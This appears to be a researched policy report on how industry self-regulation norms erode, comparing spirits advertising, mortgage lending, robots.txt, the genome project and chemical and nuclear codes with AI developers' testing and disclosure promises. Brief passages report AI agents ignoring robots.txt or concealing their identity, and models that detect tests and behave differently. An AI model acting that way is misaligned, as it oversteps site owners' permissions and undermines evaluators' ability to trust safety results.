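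Seagram tested the ban before openly breaking it. In March 1996 it ran a spot for Crown Royal whisky during a horse show on cable television. The company called this a sponsor's "message", because the code allowed sponsorship but not commercials. A director of the trade association, the Distilled Spirits Council, couldn't say whether the spot violated the code and told the Los Angeles Times, "I don't think it is an issue". In June Seagram ran the spot as a commercial on an NBC affiliate in Corpus Christi, Texas.

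Seagram complained that the ban penalised spirits while beer and wine faced no restriction. Brewers spent $626 million on television advertising in 1995, nearly three times what distillers spent on all advertising, according to Council figures published in the Los Angeles Times (1997). Spirits sales had also been falling for 15 years, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads* suggested this as a motive. If so, distillers were keeping to a voluntary ban while losing drinkers to companies it didn't cover.

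The Council repealed the ban for everyone on 7 November 1996, about five months after the Texas commercial, instead of censuring Seagram. It defended television advertising as protected speech. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a Supreme Court decision had also encouraged the repeal, so Seagram's example was not the only cause.

The distillers still needed broadcasters to carry their commercials, and station owners resisted. In 1997 Seagram added a six-second appeal for responsible drinking to win more of them over, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Seagram Ads To Encourage Responsibility*. President Clinton asked broadcasters to refuse the advertisements and urged the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses them, to consider its options. More than 2,000 radio stations and cable programmes accepted liquor advertising over the next few years. The national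 broadcast networks kept to the old ban until December 2001, five years after the distillers had abandoned it, when NBC made a deal with the maker of Smirnoff vodka. NBC dropped the plan the following March, after doctors criticised it and members of Congress threatened hearings, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NBC halts liquor ad plan*.

The distillers moved to a code on where and how they advertise, with published rulings on complaints. The Distilled Spirits Council's *Semi Annual Code Report January 2004 December 2004* records a 2004 complaint by a member of the industry that a Hennessy advertisement in the magazine *Vibe* broke the placement rules. The new code was more transparent than the ban, but it allowed the advertising that the ban was meant to prevent.

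### Mortgage lending before 2008

Mortgage lenders were expected to turn away applicants who seemed unlikely to repay, though they had made no joint pledge to do so. They mostly had good reason to turn them away, since a bad loan cost them money. Subprime loans, which go to riskier borrowers, grew from 9% of new American mortgages in 2000 to 20% in 2006. Many lenders entered the business, including large institutions.

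Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2009), in *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, studied whether those newcomers changed how existing lenders behaved. American lenders must report loan applications by law, and the researchers used more than 50 million of them, from 387 metropolitan areas between 2000 and 2006. The law did not require lenders to identify which applications were subprime, so the researchers relied on a government list of lenders that specialised in subprime loans.

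For each area and year, they separated lenders already active there when the year began (incumbents) from those that arrived during the year (entrants). They then compared incumbents' denial rate, the share of applications they rejected, with the share of applications that went to entrants. Their regression compares each area with itself over time and removes changes common to the whole country. It also accounts for house prices, income, unemployment, self-employment, population, the number of lenders and the number of applications.

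| Market | Change in incumbents' denial rate when entrants' share rises by 10 percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Subprime | −1.49 points | 0.32 |
| Prime | −0.23 points | 0.14 |
| All lenders | +0.24 points | 0.28 |

The subprime estimate is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest. Subprime incumbents rejected about 51% of applications on average, and a 10-point rise in entrants' share was associated with a fall to about 49.5%. The prime estimate is much smaller and only weakly significant. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues describe the combined result as a rise in denials, but it is smaller than its standard error, so it is weak evidence of a rise.

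They interpret the subprime result as evidence that entrants "forced" local lenders to cut their standards. Entrants could borrow at 2.7%, compared with 2.9% for incumbents. Those in the subprime market also rejected slightly fewer applicants, about 47%. An incumbent that stayed strict would have lost some borrowers to them. The data don't include the lenders' reasons, however, and no single company can be identified as the first to lower its standards.

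Entrants also chose where to go, and may have preferred places where lending was about to loosen anyway. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues addressed part of this concern by finding almost no correlation between incumbents' earlier denial rates and later entry, but they still urged caution about treating their estimates as causal. In the abstract of the 2008 version, they described entry as "triggering" the decline in incumbents' standards, but in that of the 2012 journal version they led with growing demand for credit. The study therefore supports competitive pressure as one cause of looser lending, though probably not the largest.

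Another cause was that lenders increasingly sold their loans, which passed much of the risk to the buyers. Lenders denied a smaller share of subprime applications in areas where they sold more of their loans within a year. Late payments rose more sharply afterward in the areas where applications had grown fastest. After the crisis, Congress wrote part of the old norm into law. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires lenders to make a reasonable effort to check that a borrower can repay.

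### The robots.txt convention

Under a web convention dating from 1994, a site's owner can post a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) may read which pages. The Internet Engineering Task Force made the convention a formal standard in 2022, but a crawler's operator can ignore it.

AI weakened the exchange that had made the convention attractive, because a search engine sends visitors to the sites it reads, while a chatbot can answer the question itself. When an AI summary appeared above Google's results, users clicked on one of its sources in only 1% of visits, according to Pew Research Center figures quoted in *terms.txt* (2026). *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) recorded how the owners of websites commonly used to train AI responded. According to the summary of its results in *terms.txt*, between April 2023 and April 2024 restrictions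 on AI crawlers grew from covering almost none of the text collected from these sites to covering more than 5% of it, and more than a quarter of the text from the best-maintained sites.

Whether crawlers obey robots.txt depends heavily on who runs them. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, put four increasingly strict versions of the file on one university website for two weeks each. The strictest barred most bots from every page. The researchers then measured the share of each bot's requests that went only to robots.txt, which any bot may read. GPTBot and ClaudeBot, which collect training data for OpenAI and Anthropic, scored 100%, as did Amazon's crawler. Perplexity's scored 20%, Apple's 4% and Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, 3%. Of these last three companies, only Apple had promised to respect the file. Some of the violations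 may have come from impostors, since a bot can use any name.

OpenAI's other bot, ChatGPT-User, fetches a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question. It also scored 100% under the full ban in early 2025. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) found that by autumn 2026 it no longer requested robots.txt. OpenAI says that a person starts each of these fetches, so "robots.txt rules may not apply". Anthropic makes no such exception, and its equivalent bot had read the file within the previous hour for 99.9% of its page requests. The fetcher for xAI's Grok didn't request the file and presented itself as an ordinary browser, so a site owner could not have barred it by name. The test sites admitted every crawler, so the tests did not show OpenAI or xAI breaking a ban, but a bot that never reads robots.txt cannot follow a ban set there.

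In *ScrapeBench* (2026), an agent running on a GPT model fetched robots.txt every time but complied with the sites' rules in only 14.2% of cases. A chatbot can also get around a ban on its own crawler by using someone else's copy of a page. For *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026), Seiden, Kim and colleagues served different details to each visiting bot, then questioned 18 chatbots to see which details they repeated. The chatbots often repeated material that only a search engine's crawler had received. Once a search engine had indexed a page, a later ban did little to keep it out of the chatbots' answers.

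The broadest figures come from TollBit, which sells websites a way to charge AI bots and so benefits from alarm about them. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reported that 13% of AI bot requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025. By the fourth quarter, TollBit's figure was 30%, according to Digiday. If TollBit's customers are typical, the norm eroded rapidly, though most requests still followed it.

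Website owners have turned to barriers that don't depend on goodwill, such as error messages, puzzles and decoy pages for unwanted bots. In mid-2025 TollBit counted 336% more sites blocking or redirecting AI bots than a year before. One large network now blocks AI agents by default from pages with advertising on newly registered sites, according to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026). *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) describes engineers' proposals for more detailed files, including an IETF draft that would let owners separate AI training from other uses, but a crawler could ignore those too.

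Courts offer less certain protection. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that it had used Reddit's data without permission. In August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against an AI shopping agent. The developer had chosen not to have the agent identify itself to the retailer's site.

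### Four points of comparison

| Case | Was the departure visible? | Did it pay at once? | Was the departer central? | Could anyone punish it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Yes, though the preparations were not | Yes, in test results | Yes | Only by testing too |
| Spirits advertising | Yes | Doubtful, since many stations refused | Yes | Broadcasters could, and did |
| Mortgage lending | Barely | Yes, with losses later | No, newcomers led | Rivals could not |
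| robots.txt | To the site's owner, if the bot gave its real name | Yes, in pages collected | Some were | Owners could block or sue |

**Visibility.** Everyone could see a television commercial, and foreign governments could detect an atmospheric nuclear test. Outsiders can notice a missing system card just as easily, but they may discover a skipped safety test, like a lenient loan decision, only after something goes wrong. As with the Soviet preparations, a developer can also keep a promise not to release a dangerous model while building one, and so be ready on the day it drops the promise.

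Lenders won borrowers immediately, and the defaults came years later. An AI developer that releases early would also earn money before any serious harm appeared. But lenders that kept their loans risked their own money on every decision, whereas much of the harm from an AI model could fall on strangers. Seagram's immediate gain was less clear. According to the Cato Institute, its commercials had run on only four local stations by October 1996.

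**Central members.** The moratorium survived France's tests but not the Soviet Union's, and the distillers' ban survived a breach by Allied Domecq but not one by Seagram, which sold the country's leading brand of spirits. AI has only a handful of leading developers, so a departure by one would be hard for the others to overlook. In this respect AI looks more like the moratorium than the mortgage market, where Dell'Ariccia and colleagues counted 7,226 lenders in 2000.

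But newcomers seem to have influenced the subprime lenders, and brewers who had never accepted the distillers' ban helped undermine it. The newcomers and the brewers were competing for the same customers as the companies that kept the norm, whereas France took nothing from the superpowers by testing nuclear weapons. An AI developer that never joined a norm can therefore still weaken it once its model is good enough to win the leaders' customers.

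The United States could punish the Soviet Union for resuming nuclear tests only by testing too, which ended the moratorium. AI developers are in much the same position, since none can stop a rival's release and the easiest response is to relax their own rules. Website owners can each block a crawler that breaks their rules, but people at risk from a dangerous model have no similar way to protect themselves.

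The broadcasters held out longest. They controlled the airtime the distillers needed, did not compete with them, and had reason to fear Congress. Companies that rent out computing power or sell access to other firms' models could play a similar role in AI by refusing to carry models their developers had not tested. That would do little to stop a developer that has its own data centres or publishes its weights for anyone to copy.

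## Which norms held after someone broke them, and why?

Broadcasters could keep liquor advertising off the air for years because distillers needed their airtime. The funders of the Human Genome Project had more power over the laboratories that sequenced human DNA, since they paid for nearly all the work. Their norm of rapid, open publication outlasted a commercial rival that restricted its data. Scientists' norm against making gene-edited babies also survived a breach, with help from a criminal court. The chemical industry's safety programme survived and gained members, but they cut their pollution no faster than other companies did, which shows that a norm can keep its supporters without changing what they do.

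### The Human Genome Project

Laboratories in six countries took part in the Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003 on public and charitable money. A 1992 American policy gave them six months to release their data. In February 1996, the project's leaders met in Bermuda and agreed that sequences should go online for anyone to use, preferably within a day. This rule and the reasons for it became known as the Bermuda Principles.

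*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) shows that the agreement had less support than it appeared to. Two biologists, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, had brought the practice from their research on nematode worms, where early sharing helped laboratories catch errors and coordinate their work. Daily release would also make it harder to patent genes whose function nobody knew. Official accounts recorded a unanimous vote, but the geneticist Maynard Olson, who had boycotted the meeting, doubted that even a majority agreed. Craig Venter, who ran a sequencing institute, argued in *Science* against making every laboratory publish data that nobody had properly checked. Francis Collins, who led the American side of the project, later recalled that most people in the room had no authority to make the decision.

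The funders did have that authority. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing, and in 1996 both made rapid release a condition of their grants. The NIH could not forbid patents under American law, but it told laboratories that it would watch for attempts to patent large blocks of raw sequence. From 1997 a laboratory could reserve no more of the genome for sequencing than about three times the amount it had released the year before. Germany, France and Japan had to make exceptions to their own data policies to stay in the project, and China had to accept daily release before it could join in 1999.

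In May 1998 Venter launched Celera, which aimed to sequence the whole genome within three years and sell access to it. He planned to file preliminary patents on more than 6,000 genes, according to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*. Academics could eventually use Celera's data for free in non-commercial research, but they couldn't redistribute it, and commercial users needed a licence. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) cites figures showing that drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access.

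The public project kept its release rule but changed its schedule. It moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and decided to publish a rough draft first, so that most of the genome would be in the public domain as soon as possible. According to yourgenome, the Wellcome Trust was already considering a request from one of its main laboratories to speed up when news of Celera broke, although many observers credited Celera with the acceleration. Publishing a draft also meant temporarily setting aside the goal of a near-perfect sequence. Competition therefore weakened the project's standard for accuracy, which no funder had made a condition of payment in the way the release rule was.

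Celera and the public project both published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped there, while the public project continued and by 2003 had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft. Celera's customers had known this would happen, but Venter said they paid anyway because they didn't want to wait two years.

Williams used this two-year gap to measure how much Celera's restrictions held back research and diagnostic testing. Of 27,882 known genes, she identified 1,682 that Celera had sequenced first and therefore controlled until the public project caught up. By 2009, researchers had published an average of 1.2 papers per Celera gene on its links to diseases or other traits, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. About 3% of the Celera genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

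Those differences could be misleading, because the public project had targeted medically important genes first and left Celera with less promising ones. Williams therefore followed the same genes over time. While Celera controlled a gene, researchers published 0.11 fewer papers on it a year, about 45% of the average for all genes. She also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project re-sequenced in 2002 with the 635 that it re-sequenced in 2003. Earlier scientific interest in a gene didn't predict which group it fell into, so which genes spent an extra year under Celera's terms was close to random. The two groups soon had similar numbers of new papers, but in 2008 the genes that had waited longer still had fewer known links to traits.

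Across her tests, Williams estimated that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%. She notes that this doesn't measure the effect of Celera's entry, which may have sped up the sequencing of the whole genome. Her results still suggest that the public project did a lot of good by keeping its norm, because Celera lost control of each gene once the project released it.

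This remedy depended on what the norm protected. An open copy of a gene sequence makes a closed copy nearly worthless, so the public project could undo Celera's departure from the norm by continuing to publish. Norms of restraint lack this remedy, because a developer that tests its own model thoroughly doesn't make a rival's untested model safer. Some AI transparency norms are closer to the genome case, since a company that publishes a safety finding reduces the harm done by a rival that kept the same finding secret.

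The public laboratories also didn't need customers, so Celera could take prestige from them but not income. Even some businesses wanted open data. The drug company Merck had paid for Waterston's team to release gene sequences within 48 hours, because it worried that other companies' broad patents would hinder drug development. By August 1995 the team had released about 163,000 sequences.

Laboratories never fully followed the Bermuda Principles. In 1997, when participants reaffirmed them at a second meeting, some centres were releasing data only once a quarter, and Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that few ever managed daily release. But before the project, a successful researcher "held onto their own data as long as they could", as a participant recalls in the UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research*. Even quarterly release was a good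 deal faster than that, and faster than the six months the old policy allowed.

### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. The organisers of a 2015 international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to try this in patients until researchers had settled the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. In November 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos in which he had edited a gene to try to make the children resistant to HIV.

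The organisers of a second summit, in Hong Kong, called He Jiankui's work irresponsible, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and convicted two of his colleagues. China later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, but Russia's health ministry called this premature.

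He Jiankui's breach didn't set off a race. He lost his job and went to prison, and the scientists who held back had no patients or sales for him to take. The norm's effect is hard to separate from the law's, because many countries already banned heritable genome editing and China punished him severely. The case is therefore better evidence that scientists and courts together can contain one person than that scientific disapproval can do so alone.

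Companies have since put the norm under more pressure. In 2025 American start-ups, including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced that they would work on editing embryos, and Preventive said it had raised about $30 million. They promised to start with safety research. In May of that year three professional and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy had called for a ten-year moratorium. American regulators can't approve a clinical trial, because Congress forbids them to consider one, but a company could look for a country with looser rules. If one start-up began selling the procedure there, its competitors would have a commercial reason to follow, which He's academic colleagues never had.

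### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. Nash, who has catalogued environmental codes in American industries, observes that trade associations impose such codes where the public thinks an industry lacks self-control or can't be trusted. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted one, Responsible Care, and made it a condition of membership.

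The code included more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For instance, it required companies to keep reducing their waste without saying by how much. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each year members assessed their own progress and their chief executives signed the results. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its stated policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so.

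King and Lenox could check what members did because American plants must report their toxic emissions to the government, whether or not they belong to a programme. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what its size and type of production would predict. Dirtier companies were more likely to join. Members improved more slowly than non-members in some of the models, and significantly faster in none. The gap lost statistical significance when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, but that estimate relied only on companies that joined or left during the period.

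The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half between 1987 and 1996, so members did become cleaner. But companies outside the programme began improving faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to the companies that hadn't joined.

If companies with stubborn pollution problems were more likely to join Responsible Care, members could compare badly with non-members even if the programme helped them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to avoid this problem by using reasons for joining that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might lead the whole company to join without directly affecting its plant in Louisiana. They estimated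 that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the estimated increase was equal to more than three years of cuts.

This estimate assumes that a company doesn't transfer cleaner technology between its plants. An earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, which covered fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, found no average benefit from membership. It found a 7% to 9% increase in pollution in only some versions of the analysis. The studies agree more on the lack of improvement than on the size of any harm.

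*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership in the voluntary code prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. Another method gave a reduction less than a quarter as large. The code may have worked better on accidents than on routine pollution because an accident damages the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A code without penalties may still teach companies to do what is in their own interest.

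The association rebuilt the programme in the early 2000s. By 2002 only 25% of its requirements went beyond the law, compared with 87% in 1988, according to Quality Digest. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and a security programme that outsiders would verify. From 2005 every member needed third-party certification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits his research with Lenox for helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise".

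Two later studies, however, found that compulsory certification had no detectable effect. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared the emissions of members and other chemical plants before and after the requirement began. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined accidents. An auditor can confirm that a company has a management system without making the company pollute less.

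| Study | Plants and years | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Membership: no faster improvement in emissions |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Membership: 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Membership: 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Certification: no detectable change in emissions |
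| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | Certification: no detectable change in accidents |

### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied the institute, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Its inspection teams, which include experienced staff from other operators, visit and grade each plant. The chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's, so a badly run plant embarrasses its owner. It also raises the owner's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account when it sets them.

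The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up INPO's efforts with its power to shut a plant down. Rees called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO could persuade operators in private because they knew that refusing could lead to a shutdown.

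The evidence that INPO worked is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that almost every company in a concentrated industry tends to join such a programme at once, which leaves no similar outsiders for comparison. The operators might have become safer after Three Mile Island even without INPO, because of pressure from the commission and their own fear of another accident.

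Cooperation was also easier because there were few reactor operators and regulation limited competition between them. An operator that shared a safety lesson or closed a reactor for repairs was therefore unlikely to lose customers to a careless rival. An accident at any plant could turn the public against all the operators. Every operator needed a licence, so no company could undercut the rest by staying outside the rules. Leading AI developers are also few, and a disaster caused by one would probably hurt the others, but they compete hard for customers and some of their rivals have never accepted the same norms.

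### Norms in name and in practice

Responsible Care looked healthy by the measures a trade association would naturally report. The number of participating chemical companies rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and the code required each to report on its progress. The genome laboratories looked worse because they kept missing their deadline, but they published far sooner than they otherwise would have. To find out whether a norm still matters, one has to compare its followers with similar companies outside it, or with their own earlier conduct.

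That is difficult for AI. King and Lenox relied on emissions reports that the law required from both members and non-members, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. Outsiders judging how carefully an AI company tests its models depend mostly on what the company publishes. More safety frameworks could mean that developers have become more careful, or only that they have become better at writing frameworks. Pledges may also attract the companies with the most to gain from looking responsible, as Responsible Care attracted chemical companies that polluted more.

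The cases suggest that financial pressure can help a norm survive. A funder held the genome project together, and the nuclear insurer played a similar but smaller role. AI developers get their money from investors and customers, many of whom would like a better model sooner. Large customers, including governments, could make payment conditional on safety testing, but they would have to want the tests more than early access to the model.

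Inspection is also common among the norms that held, though certification in the chemical industry shows that it can achieve little by itself. INPO's inspectors had expert knowledge of the plants, gave grades that affected the owners' costs, and could turn to a regulator. Outside testers examine some AI models before release, usually at the developer's invitation. King and Lenox proposed that effective self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can also impose penalties, and few AI testers can impose them.

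Expulsion mattered most where membership was valuable. A laboratory expelled from the genome project lost its part in the most sought-after work in biology. Responsible Care's rules allowed expulsion, but it never expelled anyone, partly because competition law often limits how far rivals may punish each other. AI companies would face the same legal difficulty in disciplining one another, and no industry body controls anything a frontier developer needs. The Seoul signatories that missed the deadline for a safety framework kept their models and customers and remained on the list of signatories.

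The threat of legal action backed INPO, the nuclear industry's institute, and, in China, the norm on edited embryos. The regulator behind such a threat doesn't have to understand the technology better than the industry does. INPO did most of the inspecting itself, and operators had a reason to listen because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close their plants. AI developers now face some legal duties too, though California lets them write their own safety frameworks.

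## Do developers still publish and test as they promised?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card on the model's dangers and how it had tested for them. But it withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training methods from the accompanying technical report, citing competition and safety. OpenAI had been far more open about GPT-3. Withholding these details broke no promise, because the White House commitments came four months later. Companies that made those commitments agreed to report what a model could do, where it fell short and what safety tests had found, but not how they had built it.

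Companies can therefore be secretive about training and still keep their promises. Cases are harder to judge when a company published its safety findings late, published none, or had less time to look for problems.

### System cards that came late or not at all

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 but published no model card for about three weeks. It explained that the first release had been experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would not write a system card because the model was not at the frontier.

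Google's explanation is weaker than OpenAI's, since people can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one. OpenAI already offered stronger reasoning models, so GPT-4.1 arguably fell outside both versions of the White House commitments. Still, both companies decided for themselves which releases the norm covered.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with neither a card nor an explanation. It did not respond when Fortune asked whether a card existed, according to the article reposted in Today Headline's *xAI's newest model, Grok 4, is missing a key safety report*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI had not signed the White House commitments. It had signed the Seoul ones, which Fortune described as including a promise to disclose a model's capabilities, inappropriate uses and risk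 assessments.

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called it "reckless" to launch Grok 4 without a model card. He pointed out that the model was behaving in ways xAI had not documented, such as looking up Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI published a model card in August, about six weeks after the launch, too late for early customers to consider it when deciding whether to use the model.

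### What companies published in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic did more than the norm required by publishing a system card for Claude Mythos, a model it was withholding from the public because attackers could have used it to break into most of the world's software. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access, so that they could find and repair flaws, as the blogger thezvi described in *Claude Mythos*. Outsiders could not test the model, so they had to take much of what the card said on trust.

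Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found documented testing at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the first half of 2026. All three had outside testing partners and rewarded people who reported flaws. They also tested "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the usual refusals and so better show what a model could do for an attacker. Google DeepMind's model cards were less detailed than the other two companies' documents. Meta was testing more than before but did not test for manipulation, and xAI had no data on whether its models could carry out AI research. Reviewers found little or nothing to assess at Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai.

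SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, looked for published safety results on 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found results for 31, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it concerned a named model and a specific issue, such as harmful answers, privacy or resistance to attempts to get around the model's safeguards. It did not count general statements that a developer had tested a model.

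The 3.6% figure probably makes Chinese developers look worse than a count of major launches would. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis did not count a main model's result toward its other sizes and versions. A developer that released its best model in ten sizes and tested only one could therefore score 10%. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages, and it gave no comparable figure for American developers.

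Two of its other findings don't depend on how one counts sizes. Only nine of the 31 models had their test results published by launch, and no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. The companies may have run such tests privately. DeepSeek says it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks, which is consistent with its promise in the Chinese commitments, but outsiders can't check this without results for specific models.

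Mistral, Europe's leading developer, has no better record. It still had no safety framework in June 2026, and it failed all five risk indicators in the 2025 edition of an index that compares what AI companies disclose.

### Three editions of the transparency index

Academic researchers launched *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) to encourage developers to share more information. They score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators. About a third concern the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power. Another third concern the model itself, including its risks, and the rest cover how people use it and what happens after release.

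| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Mean score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public sources | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies wrote reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 companies wrote reports, and researchers compiled 6 | 41 | 95 |

Mean transparency scores rose sharply and then fell almost all the way back, but much of the rise came from a change of method. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), researchers asked companies to report on every indicator, and companies could include previously unpublished information. On average, each company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators.

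The fall is even harder to interpret because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only nine of the old indicators unchanged. It adapted 36 and added 55, often with a stricter test. A company could once earn a point for describing several of its model's capabilities in general terms, but now it had to list those it had deliberately trained for. The sample also changed, with Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI included for the first time.

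Changes in individual scores are a little more informative. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14, although both wrote their own reports in both years. Mistral lost 37 and Anthropic 5, but both had submitted reports in 2024 and didn't in 2025, so the researchers had only their public documents to assess. Google lost 6 and Amazon 2. All of these companies faced the new indicators, so stricter criteria alone are unlikely to explain why Meta fell so much further than Google.

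Participation also fell, which is evidence of decline that doesn't depend on the indicators. In 2024, 14 of the 19 developers that the researchers contacted agreed to write a report. In 2025, only 7 of 23 did. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency didn't suit a business that sells to other companies. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but stopped in 2025, even though its overall score of 66 was far above the 25 it had received in 2023.

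The most relevant result for safety norms is that companies publish more about their models' abilities than about their risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of ability, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI both tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Only IBM gave outsiders enough code and detail to repeat its risk tests.

### Quiet changes to the promises

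Companies can also rewrite their safety frameworks, which the Seoul commitments allow if they explain the changes publicly. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve framework revisions and checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn about each substantive change.

When companies published an account of a revision, they left out 30% of the changes and described another 34% too vaguely for a reader to tell what had changed or in which direction. They omitted or vaguely described 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Across the industry, companies replaced nine files with altered text under the same version label or web address, so two people could have different documents with the same name.

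Zhu also found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. That figure is probably somewhat high, because Zhu counted a commitment as weaker whenever it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. A Claude language model did the first round of classifying the changes, and no second person classified them independently. The result still agrees with the institute's finding that several leading developers have loosened their pause commitments.

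Since version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic has published a marked-up copy that shows every change. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found five substantive changes, all of them marked. Readers who relied only on Anthropic's own summaries would have missed or misunderstood two of them.

### Time and access for testers

Published results are less useful if a company rushed the tests. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to assess its latest models, compared with several months previously. A person who had tested GPT-4 said OpenAI had allowed six months for testing. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to release quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it still tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

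Both accounts could be true. Automation lets a company run known tests much faster, but it does less to help outside experts find problems that nobody has written a test for. According to one of the newspaper's sources, some of the dangers in GPT-4 were discovered only months into testing. Outsiders can't know what OpenAI would have found with those extra months, so they can't tell how much it lost by moving faster.

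Testing still affects some releases. The International AI Safety Report (2026) says that in 2025 several companies strengthened a model's safeguards because their tests could not rule out that it would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is how safety frameworks are meant to work. But the report also warns that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A good result is therefore less reassuring than it once was, even when a company tests as carefully as before.

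Outside testing has become common among the leading companies, but it is seldom independent. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no developer let an independent party review its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay their outside testers, and other companies disclosed little about whether testers were free to publish their findings. No company had run a trial to measure how much its flagship model helped people cause harm. Such trials are slow and expensive because they compare people who have access to the model with people who don't.

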